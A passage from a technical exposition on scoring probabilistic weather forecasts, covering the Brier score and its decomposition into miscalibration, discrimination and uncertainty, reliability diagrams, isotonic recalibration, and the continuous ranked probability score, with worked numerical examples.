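The best constant forecast is the observed frequency, 30%, but a forecaster doesn't know it in advance and would normally use past records, which might suggest 20%. Recognising that the period will be wetter than usual improves the score only from 0.44 to 0.42, while telling the wet occasions from the dry ones improves it from 0.42 to 0.19. Brier remarked that anyone who hopes to beat the system with unjustified zeros and ones "is fooling nobody but himself", and a forecaster who always rules out rain does get the worst score of the four, although she is right seven times out of ten.

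He also compared stated probabilities with what happened in a longer series of 85 rain forecasts:

| Stated probability of rain | Observed frequency of rain |
|---|---|
| 0.00–0.19 | 0.07 |
| 0.20–0.39 | 0.10 |
| 0.40–0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.60–0.79 | 0.40 |
| 0.80–1.00 | 0.50 |

Rain became more frequent as the stated probability rose, so the forecasts carried information. But the stated probabilities were far too high, and rain followed only half of the forecasts of 80% or more. Brier advised adjusting the scale. The observed frequencies are rough, since 85 forecasts in five classes give an average of 17 per class, and a frequency of 0.40 from 17 cases has a standard error of about 0.12. Even so, 0.40 is well below the 0.60 to 0.79 that the forecaster stated.

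### Splitting the mean score into three parts

The 85 forecasts ranked the occasions well by how likely the event was, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. A mean score combines these two qualities. Murphy's 1973 decomposition separates them for forecasters who use a limited set of probabilities, such as multiples of 10%.

Take all the occasions on which the forecaster stated the same probability pₖ, and let fₖ be the fraction of them on which the event happened. Each error pₖ − y is the sum of a constant part, pₖ − fₖ, and a part that varies from day to day, fₖ − y. The varying part averages zero within the group, so when we square the error and take the mean, the cross term disappears. What remains is

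(pₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ).

The second term is the variance of the outcomes within the group. Now let ȳ be the frequency of the event over all occasions, so that the variance of all the outcomes together is ȳ(1 − ȳ). This total variance equals the average variance within the groups plus the variance between them, which is the average of (fₖ − ȳ)². Substituting gives

mean Brier score = average of (pₖ − fₖ)² − average of (fₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ),

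where each group counts in proportion to its size. The three terms are miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. Many meteorologists call the first two reliability and resolution, which leads to the awkward convention that a perfectly reliable forecaster has a reliability of zero.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on 60 days and a 70% chance on another 40. It rains on 12 days in the first group and 24 in the second, so 36 of the 100 days are wet.

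| Stated | Days | Observed | (pₖ − fₖ)² | (fₖ − ȳ)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 20% | 0.01 | 0.0256 |
| 70% | 40 | 60% | 0.01 | 0.0576 |

- Miscalibration: 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.010
- Discrimination: 0.6 × 0.0256 + 0.4 × 0.0576 = 0.0384
- Uncertainty: 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.2304

The mean score is 0.010 − 0.0384 + 0.2304 = 0.202. Averaging the 100 squared errors directly gives the same number: (12 × 0.81 + 48 × 0.01 + 24 × 0.09 + 16 × 0.49)/100 = 0.202.

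Murphy's derivation was long, with repeated quadratic equations and geometrical arguments. Siegert showed in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that the three parts can be calculated from the scores of three sets of forecasts. The forecasts as issued score 0.202. If the forecaster had instead said 20% and 60%, which is how often the event happened after her forecasts, she would have scored 0.192. Saying 36% every day would have scored 0.2304. Miscalibration is the score of the issued forecasts minus that of the recalibrated ones, 0.202 − 0.192 = 0.010. Discrimination is the improvement of the recalibrated forecasts over the constant one, 0.2304 − 0.192 = 0.0384. Uncertainty is the score of the constant forecast, 0.2304.

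This method works for any score. The logarithmic score over the same 100 days is 0.605 for the issued forecasts, 0.569 for the recalibrated ones and 0.653 for the constant forecast, so miscalibration is 0.036 and discrimination is 0.084. Miscalibration cancels about 42% of the benefit of discrimination, compared with 26% under the Brier score. Most of the difference comes from the 60 days with a 10% forecast, because the logarithmic score penalizes understating a small probability more heavily than the Brier score does.

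Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved the general result for every strictly proper score and any finite number of categories. In terms of entropy H and divergence d, a forecaster who states p when the outcomes follow f expects to pay H(f) + d(p, f). Write c for the climatology, which is the average of f over all forecasts. Someone who always forecasts c pays H(f) + d(c, f) for the same outcomes. Her penalty is linear in f, so it averages H(c). The average of H(f) is therefore H(c) minus the average of d(c, f), and

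mean score = average of d(p, f) − average of d(c, f) + H(c).

With the squared penalty, this decomposition is Murphy's formula. Because the score is proper, the divergences are never negative, so miscalibration always worsens the score and discrimination always improves it. Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg obtained a similar result for yes-or-no events in 1982, but few atmospheric scientists knew of it, and Bröcker came across it only late in his work.

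He also explained in what sense discrimination measures information. Suppose forecaster A could statistically imitate B's forecasts by adding randomness to her own. Then A's discrimination is at least as high as B's under every strictly proper score. But a forecaster who knows more can still get a worse total score if she is badly calibrated.

Wilson's *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts* compares a Canadian system with one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on the same observations. Its figures, taken from practice, show miscalibration spoiling a forecast.

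| System | Mean Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian | 0.224 | 0.048 | 0.064 | 0.241 |
| ECMWF | 0.244 | 0.063 | 0.060 | 0.241 |

The ECMWF forecasts did worse than a constant forecast of the overall frequency, which would have scored 0.241. But they distinguished cases where the event occurred from cases where it didn't almost as well as the Canadian forecasts did. About three quarters of the gap between the two systems' scores comes from miscalibration, which a user with a record of past forecasts can often correct, and the rest comes from the ECMWF forecasts' weaker discrimination.

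Wilson also warns against comparing Brier scores from different samples, because the uncertainty term depends only on the weather. Where it rains on one day in ten, a forecaster who always says 10% scores 0.09. Where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 but is no less skilled. Meteorologists therefore usually report a skill score, which measures the Brier score relative to a baseline.

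### What recalibration cannot repair

Replacing 10% with 20% and 70% with 60% removes miscalibration, but it can't split the 60 days into wetter and drier ones. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026, *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*) add a term for information that a forecaster had but did not use in the forecast. In their example, an event has a 90% chance in one situation and a 10% chance in another, equally common one. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Of this, 0.09 is unavoidable for anyone who knows only the situation, and the other 0.16 comes from ignoring the situation. Adjusting the stated number can't remove that 0.16, because the forecaster states the same number in both situations.

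A forecast is calibrated only with respect to the cases it distinguishes, and a calibration check alone can't reveal the information it neglects. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado estimate the loss from neglecting that information by comparing the forecasts with those of a richer reference model, so the quality of that model limits the accuracy of the estimate.

They also point out that an average of calibrated forecasts is generally not calibrated. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and each of two forecasters has evidence that is right on 80% of rainy days and 80% of dry days, with independent errors. Each forecasts an 80% or 20% chance of rain, and each is calibrated. When both forecast 80%, their average is 80%, but it rains on 94% of those days because two independent pieces of evidence agree. The average discriminates better than either forecaster but still needs recalibration. Forecasters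 who combine several weather models should therefore check the calibration of the combined forecast as well as that of each model.

### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram graphs the kind of information in Brier's table of 85 forecasts. The stated probability is on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency is on the vertical axis, so calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. Points fall below the diagonal when the forecaster overstated the probability, as Brier's forecaster did.

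Wilson's instructions include a horizontal line at the overall frequency ȳ. The miscalibration term is the average squared vertical distance of the points from the diagonal, and the discrimination term is their average squared distance from the horizontal line. On a third line, halfway between these two, the terms cancel and the forecasts do no better than the constant forecast. A small histogram underneath shows how often the forecaster used each probability, so the reader can see how sharp the forecasts are and whether a point represents 5 forecasts or 500.

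Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* gives an example with 64 forecasts and 30 events. The last column shows the result of a recalibration method explained below.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events | Observed frequency | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 2 | 25% | 21% |
| 25% | 16 | 3 | 19% | 21% |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% | 45% |
| 75% | 12 | 9 | 75% | 75% |
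| 100% | 8 | 7 | 88% | 88% |

The mean score is 0.199, with miscalibration 0.012, discrimination 0.061 and uncertainty 0.249. The diagram is close to the diagonal from 25% upward, but the event occurred on 25% of the eight occasions when the forecast was 0%. That is closer to the overall frequency of 47% than to 0%, so forecasting 47% on those occasions would have given a better score.

A forecast can be right on average and still distinguish poorly between individual cases. Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, analysed experimental forecasts of aircraft icing near large US cities. In the outlooks for 12 to 18 hours ahead, the mean forecast and the observed frequency were both 52%, but the mean probability was 59% when icing occurred and 45% when it didn't. The forecasts for the next 1 to 8 hours were too high on average, at 46% against an observed 35%, but they separated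 the cases much better, with means of 66% when icing occurred and 37% when it didn't. Brown's summary statistics imply Brier scores of about 0.21 for the outlooks and 0.17 for the short-term forecasts, although the two sets cover different periods and the short-term event was slightly easier to forecast.

### The choice of bins and isotonic regression

Grouping is easy when forecasters use only round probabilities. But statistical models produce values such as 0.2317 and 0.2318, so almost every forecast is unique. If each forecast forms its own group, the observed frequency in each group is 0 or 1. The formula then gives perfect discrimination, and the whole score counts as miscalibration, even for an excellent forecaster. Analysts have therefore sorted forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plotted one point for each bin.

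The shape of a reliability diagram depends on the bins. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) examined one-day-ahead forecasts of rain at Niamey, Niger, for 86 days between July and September 2016. They drew the diagram for one forecasting method with 9, 10 and 11 equally wide bins, and the three versions look very different. One has a sharp upward spike near 25%, caused by a bin that contains few forecasts.

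Chance inflates both miscalibration and discrimination, even with well-chosen groups. When a calibrated forecaster says 30% on 20 days, the observed frequency typically misses 30% by about 10 percentage points. On average, this noise adds pₖ(1 − pₖ)/n to the miscalibration term for each group, for a total of 0.003 over the 100 days at 10% and 70%. The observed 0.010 is clearly more than that, but with ten groups instead of two, noise alone would produce a similar figure.

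With binning, the three parts also no longer add up to the score. Siegert explains that the usual calculation replaces each forecast with its bin's average, so it decomposes the score of those averages instead of the score of the issued forecasts. Computing the parts as differences between actual mean scores avoids this, but it still requires a good way to recalibrate the forecasts.

Dimitriadis and colleagues propose isotonic regression, which fits the observed frequencies, requiring only that the fitted frequencies never fall as the stated probability rises. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm sorts the forecasts by probability and compares neighbouring groups. When a group has a lower frequency than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two and uses their joint frequency, repeating this until no frequency is lower than the one before it. In Kolassa's example, the frequency falls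 from 25% to 19% between the first two groups. Merging them gives 5 events in 24 forecasts, or 21%, and the remaining frequencies already rise.

The merged groups act as bins, and the data determine their number and position. Among all recalibrations that keep the order of the forecasts, this one gets the best score on the sample under every proper scoring rule. Miscalibration and discrimination can't be negative, and the three parts add up exactly. With a fixed number of bins, by contrast, the diagram generally doesn't converge to the true curve, however many forecasts one collects.

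The constraint is a mild assumption. It would fail if rain really were rarer after forecasts of 40% than after forecasts of 30%, but practitioners usually dismiss such a dip as an artefact. The greater danger is reading too much into a small sample, since the method fits the curve to the same outcomes it uses to judge the forecasts. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore draw a band around the diagonal. They simulate outcomes on the assumption that the forecasts are calibrated, redraw the curve each time, and shade the range that contains 90% of the curves. A curve that stays inside the band is compatible with calibration. The simulation treats the days as independent, but the weather on different days often is not, so the true range may be wider.

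At Niamey the 52-member ECMWF ensemble was badly calibrated. It rained after 12.5% of the forecasts that gave a probability of rain between 17% and 38%, and after 48.1% of those between 40% and 81%. The curve is flat within each range, so on this evidence rain was no more likely after a forecast of 80% than after one of 40%. The table compares the ensemble with three other methods. The last column is the mean score minus miscalibration.

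| Forecast | Mean Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.200 |
| Climatology-based reference | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.212 |
| Statistically corrected ensemble | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.214 |
| Statistical model without a weather model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.189 |

The uncertainty term is 0.244 for every forecast, which is also the score of a constant forecast of the observed frequency. The raw ensemble did worse than that, and the statistical model was best on every measure. The raw ensemble had more discrimination than its corrected version, which suggests that the correction removed some useful information along with the error, but a difference of 0.014 over 86 days is weak evidence.

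Siegert lets the analyst use any sensible recalibration and any baseline, and thinks the overall frequency is often a poor baseline because a simple forecast could exploit the weather's seasons, trends and persistence. Dimitriadis and colleagues want to fix both choices, with isotonic regression for the recalibration and the overall frequency for the baseline, so that two analysts with the same data get the same numbers. Their approach is better for comparing published results, but Siegert's objection is a good reason not to treat the discrimination term as the practical value of a forecast, since part of it may come from knowing the time of year.

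### What the score means for users

A forecast's practical value depends on what its users stand to lose. A user who trusts the forecast, such as the gardener facing frost, protects herself whenever the forecast probability p is greater than c, the cost of protection as a fraction of the loss it would prevent. In units of that loss, needless protection wastes c, and being unprotected when the event occurs costs 1 − c more than protection would have.

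Suppose many users have values of c spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the event happens after a forecast of p, each user with c above p has an avoidable loss of 1 − c, and integrating this from p to 1 gives (1 − p)²/2. If the event doesn't happen, each user with c below p has an avoidable loss of c, and integrating this from 0 to p gives p²/2. Either way the result is half the Brier score, so the mean Brier score is twice the average user's avoidable loss.

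Few real populations look like that, so the table shows who gains from a particular set of forecasts. It gives each user's average daily expense over the earlier 100 days with forecasts of 10% and 70%, including both protection and damage, as a fraction of the loss.

| Cost of protection, c | Knowing only the 36% frequency | Using the forecasts as issued | Using recalibrated forecasts (20% and 60%) |
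|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The forecasts don't affect a user with c = 0.05, who protects every day with or without them. They harm a user with c = 0.15, who goes unprotected on the days with a forecast of 10%, when the actual chance of rain is 20% and protection would have been worth the money. They also harm a user with c = 0.65, who protects on the days with a forecast of 70%, when protection isn't worth the money. The miscalibration harms only users with c between 0.1 and 0.2 or between 0.6 and 0.7. The forecasts help users with c between 0.2 and 0.6, the only ones who can benefit from the discrimination.

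A single Brier score of 0.202 does not show any of this. A Murphy diagram does, by plotting each forecaster's avoidable loss against c. If one forecaster's curve is lower everywhere, every user should prefer that forecaster, but if the curves cross, the choice depends on the user. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that the same kind of diagram can show miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty separately.

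### Rare events

Even an unskilled forecast of a rare event can have a Brier score close to zero, because the uncertainty term ȳ(1 − ȳ) is tiny. This can be misleading, as Finley's tornado forecasts show. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of his 2,803 occasions, and his yes-or-no forecasts amount to probabilities of 100% and 0%.

| Forecast | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| Finley's warnings, read as 100% and 0% | 0.0339 |
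| No tornado, every time | 0.0182 |
| The overall frequency of 1.8%, every time | 0.0179 |
| 28% after a warning and 0.85% otherwise | 0.0153 |

All four scores look excellent next to the 0.20 of an ordinary rain forecast. The useless forecast of "no tornado" beats Finley's, as it did on the percentage correct, but the decomposition also explains why. Finley's miscalibration of 0.0186, which arose because only 28 of his 100 warnings came true, far outweighed his discrimination of 0.0025. The forecast in the last row keeps his judgement about when to warn, changes only the stated probabilities, and beats both constant forecasts. Its score is 14% better than that of the constant 1.8% forecast, a substantial improvement that appears only in the third decimal place.

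Small differences like this take a long record to establish. Suppose an event happens on 1% of days. One forecaster says 1% every day. A better one, who is calibrated, says 20% on 4% of the days and 0.2% on the rest. Her expected score is 0.0084, which is 15% lower than the first forecaster's 0.0099. The daily difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.031, about 20 times its mean, so her expected lead reaches two standard errors only after about 1,700 days. That is nearly five years of daily forecasts, in which the event happens about 17 times. The same calculation gives 87 days for the recalibrated forecasts of 20% and 60%, which improve on the constant 36% by a similar 17%.

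These figures assume independent days. *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score* (2008) gives an exact expression for the sampling variance of the score from the statistics of forecasts and observations. But one wet day often follows another. As Jarman and Smith recount, Wilks (2010) compared estimates of skill for rain-probability forecasts from independent events with estimates from a series in which successive days are correlated. The correlation increases the uncertainty of the Brier score, so ignoring it makes confidence intervals too narrow. The effect grows as the event becomes rarer and as forecasts improve, because good forecasts of a correlated series must also be correlated from day to day. Wilks concluded that evaluating skilful forecasts of fairly rare events takes samples of more than 1,000, while modest samples are enough for low-skill forecasts of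 common events.

Benedetti also objected that the Brier score barely registers differences between small probabilities, even when those differences matter a great deal. More data doesn't resolve this problem. If the true chance of a flood is 1%, a forecast of 0.1% adds only 0.00008 to the expected score compared with forecasting 1%. A forecast of 1.9% adds the same amount, even though the first forecast understates the danger tenfold and the second overstates it less than twofold. Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty for the first is more than five times that for the second.

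The cost-loss interpretation explains this weakness. Someone deciding whether to evacuate cattle from a flood plain may have a c of 0.005, and a forecast of 0.1% would lead her to leave the cattle there. But the Brier score averages over users whose c is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so those with c below 0.01 make up only 1% of the population and their losses barely affect the score. An evaluator who cares mainly about such users should look at a Murphy diagram at small c, or use a score that gives them more weight.

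### The score in weather services today

The US National Weather Service has scored its rain probabilities this way for decades. *A new measure of forecast skill using the Brier score* (1988) describes the Brier score as one of the most widely used measures for such forecasts and says the service used a slightly modified version from 1963. The Weather Prediction Center, the branch of the service that prepares national forecasts, charts monthly Brier scores on its *WPC Verification* page for its probabilities of precipitation three to seven days ahead, with data to March 2025. The page also shows directly what the Center's human forecasters add, as the percentage by which they improved on the Brier score of the statistical guidance they started from, for the stations where they adjusted it.

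NOAA's *GEFS Precipitation Scores (12Z cycles; 2017–2024)* applies the Brier score to the US global ensemble. It plots, for each year, how much the ensemble's probabilities of more than 1 mm of rain in 24 hours improve on climatology, for forecasts 1, 3, 5 and 10 days ahead. Forecasts one day ahead do better than those ten days ahead, and changes from year to year show whether the system has got better.

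The World Meteorological Organization sets common measures so that centres in different countries can compare their ensembles. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lead Centre on Verification of Ensemble Prediction System* has coordinated this work since a 2005 recommendation, and a 2011 WMO meeting document lists the Brier score among the agency's measures. ECMWF's *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast* defines the Brier score for forecast users and provides reliability diagrams, which ECMWF computes by running its current model on past dates. ECMWF advises users to consult the diagrams alongside each forecast, especially monthly and seasonal ones, and to be wary of strong signals of a kind that has proved unreliable.

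## The continuous ranked probability score

The Brier score applies to one event at a time. A forecast of tomorrow's maximum temperature implies a probability for every event of the form "at most 18 °C" or "at most 25 °C". The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) combines the Brier scores for all these events.

### Ordered categories

The Brier score treats categories as unrelated labels, even when they have an order. Suppose a seasonal outlook gives 20% to a cold season, 30% to a normal one and 50% to a warm one, and the season turns out warm. Brier's original score for several categories is 0.2² + 0.3² + (1 − 0.5)² = 0.38. A forecaster who gave 30% to cold and 20% to normal would also get 0.38, although she put more probability on the category furthest from the outcome. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, a guide to the scoringrules software package, gives a more extreme example.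 If the third of three categories occurs, a forecaster who was certain of the first gets the same Brier score as one who was certain of the second.

Edward Epstein proposed a remedy, the ranked probability score (RPS), in a short note in 1969. According to *Scoring Systems for Probabilistic Forecasts of Ranked Categories based on the RPS* (2014), he based it on utility theory, and it became especially important once ensembles gave weather services probabilities for almost any variable their models predict. In its present form, the RPS is the Brier score applied to cumulative probabilities and added up:

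RPS = Σₖ (Pₖ − Oₖ)²

Here Pₖ is the forecast probability of category k or any lower one, and Oₖ is 1 if the outcome fell in category k or a lower one and 0 otherwise. For the outlook above and a warm season:

| Event | Forecast probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Cold or normal | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Cold, normal or warm | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |

The RPS is 0.29. The forecaster who swapped the probabilities of cold and normal gets 0.34, and one who gave each category one third gets 1/9 + 4/9 = 0.556. The earlier pair of forecasters both gave "warm" 40%. The one who put 50% on "normal" now scores 0.37, and the one who put 50% on "cold" scores 0.61.

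The RPS is strictly proper because each row of the table describes a yes-or-no event with its own Brier score. Honest reporting minimises the expected value of each of these scores, and the cumulative probabilities determine the category probabilities.

Comparing scores from different seasons requires care, though. A forecast of equal thirds scores 0.556 after a warm or cold season but only 0.222 after a normal one, because the middle category is never more than one step from the others. A run of normal seasons therefore improves even an unskilled forecaster's average score.

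### From categories to thresholds

Dividing a temperature forecast into three categories discards most of its information. Narrower categories add terms to the RPS, so it makes sense to multiply each term by the category width to keep the total from growing merely because there are more terms. For example, suppose that the thresholds are 2 °C apart and that the maximum temperature turns out to be 23 °C, with the same normal forecast of mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C.

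| Threshold x | Forecast chance of x or less | Was it x or less? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 °C | 0.02 | No | 0.001 |
| 18 °C | 0.16 | No | 0.025 |
| 20 °C | 0.50 | No | 0.250 |
| 22 °C | 0.84 | No | 0.708 |
| 24 °C | 0.98 | Yes | 0.001 |

The squared differences add up to 0.985, and multiplying by 2 °C gives 1.97 °C. As the steps shrink, the total approaches 1.99 °C, which is the CRPS:

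CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

The symbol 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the outcome y is at or below x and 0 otherwise. As a function of x, it steps from 0 to 1 at y, and it is the CDF that someone who knew the outcome in advance would issue. The CRPS measures the squared distance between the forecast CDF and this perfect one.

If a forecaster believes the distribution G but reports F, she adds (F(x) − G(x))² to her expected Brier score at each threshold, so she adds

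∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx

to her expected CRPS. This is zero only if the two distributions are the same, so the CRPS is strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery state the one condition, that the distributions have a finite mean.

The squared differences have no unit and the thresholds are in degrees, so the CRPS is in degrees. Converting a data set from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every score by 1.8 and does not change the rankings. But a CRPS for temperature and one for rainfall are in different units, so averaging them makes no sense.

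### Quantiles and distances

Two other formulas give the same number and bring out different things about it. One uses quantiles. If the forecaster's quantile at level α is q, the pinball loss is α(y − q) when the outcome lies above q and (1 − α)(q − y) when it lies below. The CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all levels from 0 to 1:

CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫₀¹ pinball loss of the α-quantile dα

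In the example, the 90% quantile is 22.56 °C. The outcome of 23 °C lies 0.44 °C above it, so the loss is 0.9 × 0.44 = 0.39. The 10% quantile, 17.44 °C, is much further from the outcome, but its loss is only 0.1 × 5.56 = 0.56, since a 10% quantile should lie below the outcome nine times in ten. Ten quantiles, at 5%, 15%, ..., 95%, have an average loss of 0.995, and doubling this already gives 1.99. A reasonable set of published quantiles is therefore enough for a good approximation to the CRPS.

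The other formula uses distances. Let X and X′ be two independent draws from the forecast distribution. Then

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

The first term is the average distance between draws from the forecast and the outcome. Alone, it would be an improper score, because a forecaster could minimise her expected score by putting all her probability on the median. The second term removes this incentive by subtracting an amount that grows with the forecast's spread. In the example, the draws lie 3.12 °C from the outcome on average, the second term is 1.13 °C, and the difference is again 1.99 °C.

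The two formulas agree because the distance between two numbers is the length of the set of thresholds that separate them. A threshold x separates the draw X from the outcome y with probability F(x)(1 − o) + (1 − F(x))o, where o = 1{y ≤ x}, and separates X from X′ with probability 2F(x)(1 − F(x)). Subtracting half the second probability from the first leaves F(x)² − 2F(x)o + o, which equals (F(x) − o)² because o is 0 or 1.

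For a single-value forecast, X is always the same number, so the spread term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error. If the maximum is 23 °C, a forecast of 20 °C scores 3 °C, while the distribution scores 1.99 °C. Meteorologists can therefore compare a single run of a computationally demanding model with an ensemble on the same scale, which the logarithmic score doesn't allow.

Gneiting and Raftery give another practical reason to define a score through the CDF. Rainfall has no ordinary density because the probability of exactly zero rain is positive. Suppose a forecast gives a 60% chance of a dry day and, if it rains, an exponential distribution with mean 5 mm. Its CDF jumps to 0.6 at zero, and the CRPS integral can be computed as before. The CRPS is 0.4 mm if the day stays dry and 6.9 mm if 10 mm of rain falls.

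### Normal forecasts

For many distributions the integral has an exact solution. If the forecast is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and z = (y − μ)/σ is the error in standard deviations, then

CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ]

where φ and Φ are the density and the CDF of the standard normal distribution. The table applies this to forecasts centred on 20 °C. The last column gives the expected score if the outcome really follows a normal distribution with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C.

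| Forecast | CRPS if 23 °C occurs | CRPS if 20 °C occurs | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C, no spread | 3.00 | 0 | 1.60 |
| Standard deviation 1 °C | 2.44 | 0.23 | 1.22 |
| Standard deviation 2 °C | 1.99 | 0.47 | 1.13 |
| Standard deviation 4 °C | 1.79 | 0.93 | 1.31 |

When the forecast misses by 3 °C, the widest of these distributions scores best. The best standard deviation in hindsight for that miss is 3.6 °C, and anything wider scores worse. When the forecast is exactly right, narrower distributions score better. We can't tell from either day alone which standard deviation is correct, but the expected score is lowest for the true one.

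A forecaster who believes the outcome is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and reports that distribution, expects a CRPS of σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. This expected score is the entropy of the CRPS, and it grows in proportion to σ, which matters for one of the objections below.

### Splitting the mean CRPS

A mean CRPS, like a mean Brier score, combines calibration and discrimination. The same method separates them by comparing the issued forecasts with recalibrated ones and with a constant one. For the CRPS, the constant forecast is the distribution of all the outcomes in the sample. Its mean CRPS, the uncertainty term, is half the average distance between two outcomes picked at random.

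Recalibrating a whole distribution is harder than recalibrating an event probability. For events, a forecaster can collect the days on which she said 30% and see how often it rained. In 2005, Guillem Candille and Olivier Talagrand suggested grouping the days with the same predictive distribution and replacing it with the distribution of the outcomes on those days. But in practice no two days have exactly the same predictive distribution, so each group contains one day and the whole score counts as miscalibration, just as it does for event probabilities that are all different. Candille and Talagrand recognised this problem.

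*Decomposition of the continuous ranked probability score for ensemble prediction systems* (Hersbach, 2000) gives a way to measure miscalibration and discrimination for ensembles. The method sorts the members of each ensemble and uses the gaps between neighbours. In an ensemble of ten, the CDF equals 0.6 between the sixth and seventh values. If this gap is 0.5 °C wide on average and the outcome falls below its middle 70% of the time, counting days with a wide gap more heavily, the gap adds 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.7)² = 0.005 °C to the miscalibration. The total miscalibration is the sum over all gaps, with a special rule for outcomes outside the ensemble, and discrimination is whatever remains.

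The method is fast and many meteorologists use it, but its terms are hard to interpret. Leutbecher (2016), in *Ensemble Verification II*, warns ECMWF's trainees that Hersbach's miscalibration term resembles the rank histogram but isn't equivalent to it, and that it isn't the integral of the Brier score's miscalibration over the thresholds. Averaging a term over two seasons also doesn't give the term for both seasons together, although averaging the scores does give the combined score. The discrimination term can even be negative.

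*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) compares these approaches with three others. Two of the three use the formulas above, one by splitting the Brier score at every threshold and the other by splitting the pinball loss at every quantile level, and then integrate the parts. The resulting terms are never negative, but both methods recalibrate each probability or quantile without regard to the rest of the distribution.

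Arnold and colleagues propose recalibrating whole distributions with isotonic distributional regression (IDR), which extends the isotonic regression of the previous section. One distribution is stochastically larger than another if it gives at least as high a chance of exceeding every threshold. IDR minimizes the mean CRPS on the sample under the single constraint that a stochastically larger forecast must stay at least as large after recalibration. The issued forecasts and the constant forecast both satisfy this constraint, so neither can have a lower mean CRPS than the recalibrated forecasts. This is why miscalibration and discrimination can't be negative.

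The table shows how much the choice matters for the ECMWF 52-member ensemble's one-day-ahead forecasts of 24-hour precipitation at Frankfurt Airport in 2015 and 2016. Their mean CRPS is 0.75 mm and the uncertainty is 1.21 mm.

| Method | Miscalibration (mm) | Discrimination (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Candille and Talagrand | 0.75 | 1.21 |
| Isotonic | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Quantile by quantile | 0.18 | 0.64 |
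| Threshold by threshold | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Hersbach, slightly modified | 0.08 | 0.54 |

Apart from the useless first row, the estimates of miscalibration range from 11% to 45% of the same score. Most of this range comes from different definitions of calibration. Candille and Talagrand require that, among all days with the same forecast distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. The threshold method requires only that it rains more than 5 mm on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast chance of more than 5 mm, and likewise at other thresholds. A weaker requirement gives a lower estimate of miscalibration. Arnold and colleagues prove that the isotonic estimate is always at least as large as both the threshold and quantile estimates, and no larger than Candille and Talagrand's. Hersbach's estimate is usually the smallest, but not on every data set.

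They prefer the isotonic split because it comes closest to the strict requirement without collapsing. As with isotonic regression for events, overfitting probably makes the miscalibration figure too high in small samples. Miscalibration figures from different papers can be compared only if the papers used the same method.

The isotonic constraint doesn't apply to two forecasts whose CDFs cross, because neither is stochastically larger. The CDFs of two normal distributions with different standard deviations always cross. With few comparable pairs, IDR can fit each outcome almost exactly, which is the same problem that Candille and Talagrand's method has. Arnold and colleagues avoid this by cutting off the distributions outside roughly the range of the observed outcomes, so that the mean CRPS changes by less than a thousandth. For example, the CDF of a normal forecast with mean 20 °C and standard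 deviation 2 °C crosses that of one with mean 24 °C and standard deviation 3 °C at 12 °C. If the data lie between 14 and 32 °C, the second forecast counts as larger after the cutoff.

The isotonic method's computing time grows with the square of the number of forecasts, while that of Hersbach's method grows in proportion to the number. Arnold and colleagues therefore still recommend the modified Hersbach version for very large archives of ensemble forecasts.

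They used the isotonic split to examine forecasts for Brussels, Frankfurt, London and Zurich, one to five days ahead. The mean CRPS got worse with lead time because discrimination declined. The raw ensemble discriminated very well at all four places but was poorly calibrated. The CRPS also helps to guide changes to the forecasting system at ECMWF, where developers want to know why a new version scores differently from the old one. In *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill*, Leutbecher and Haiden approximate the forecasts and observations with a normal distribution at each location and lead time, which lets them trace a change in the CRPS to a few properties such as the mean and variance of the error.

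### Variable places dominate the average

An honest forecaster's expected CRPS is proportional to the spread of the forecast, so cases that are hard to predict contribute most to a mean CRPS. Bolin and Wallin (2019) argue in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* that this can distort comparisons between models.

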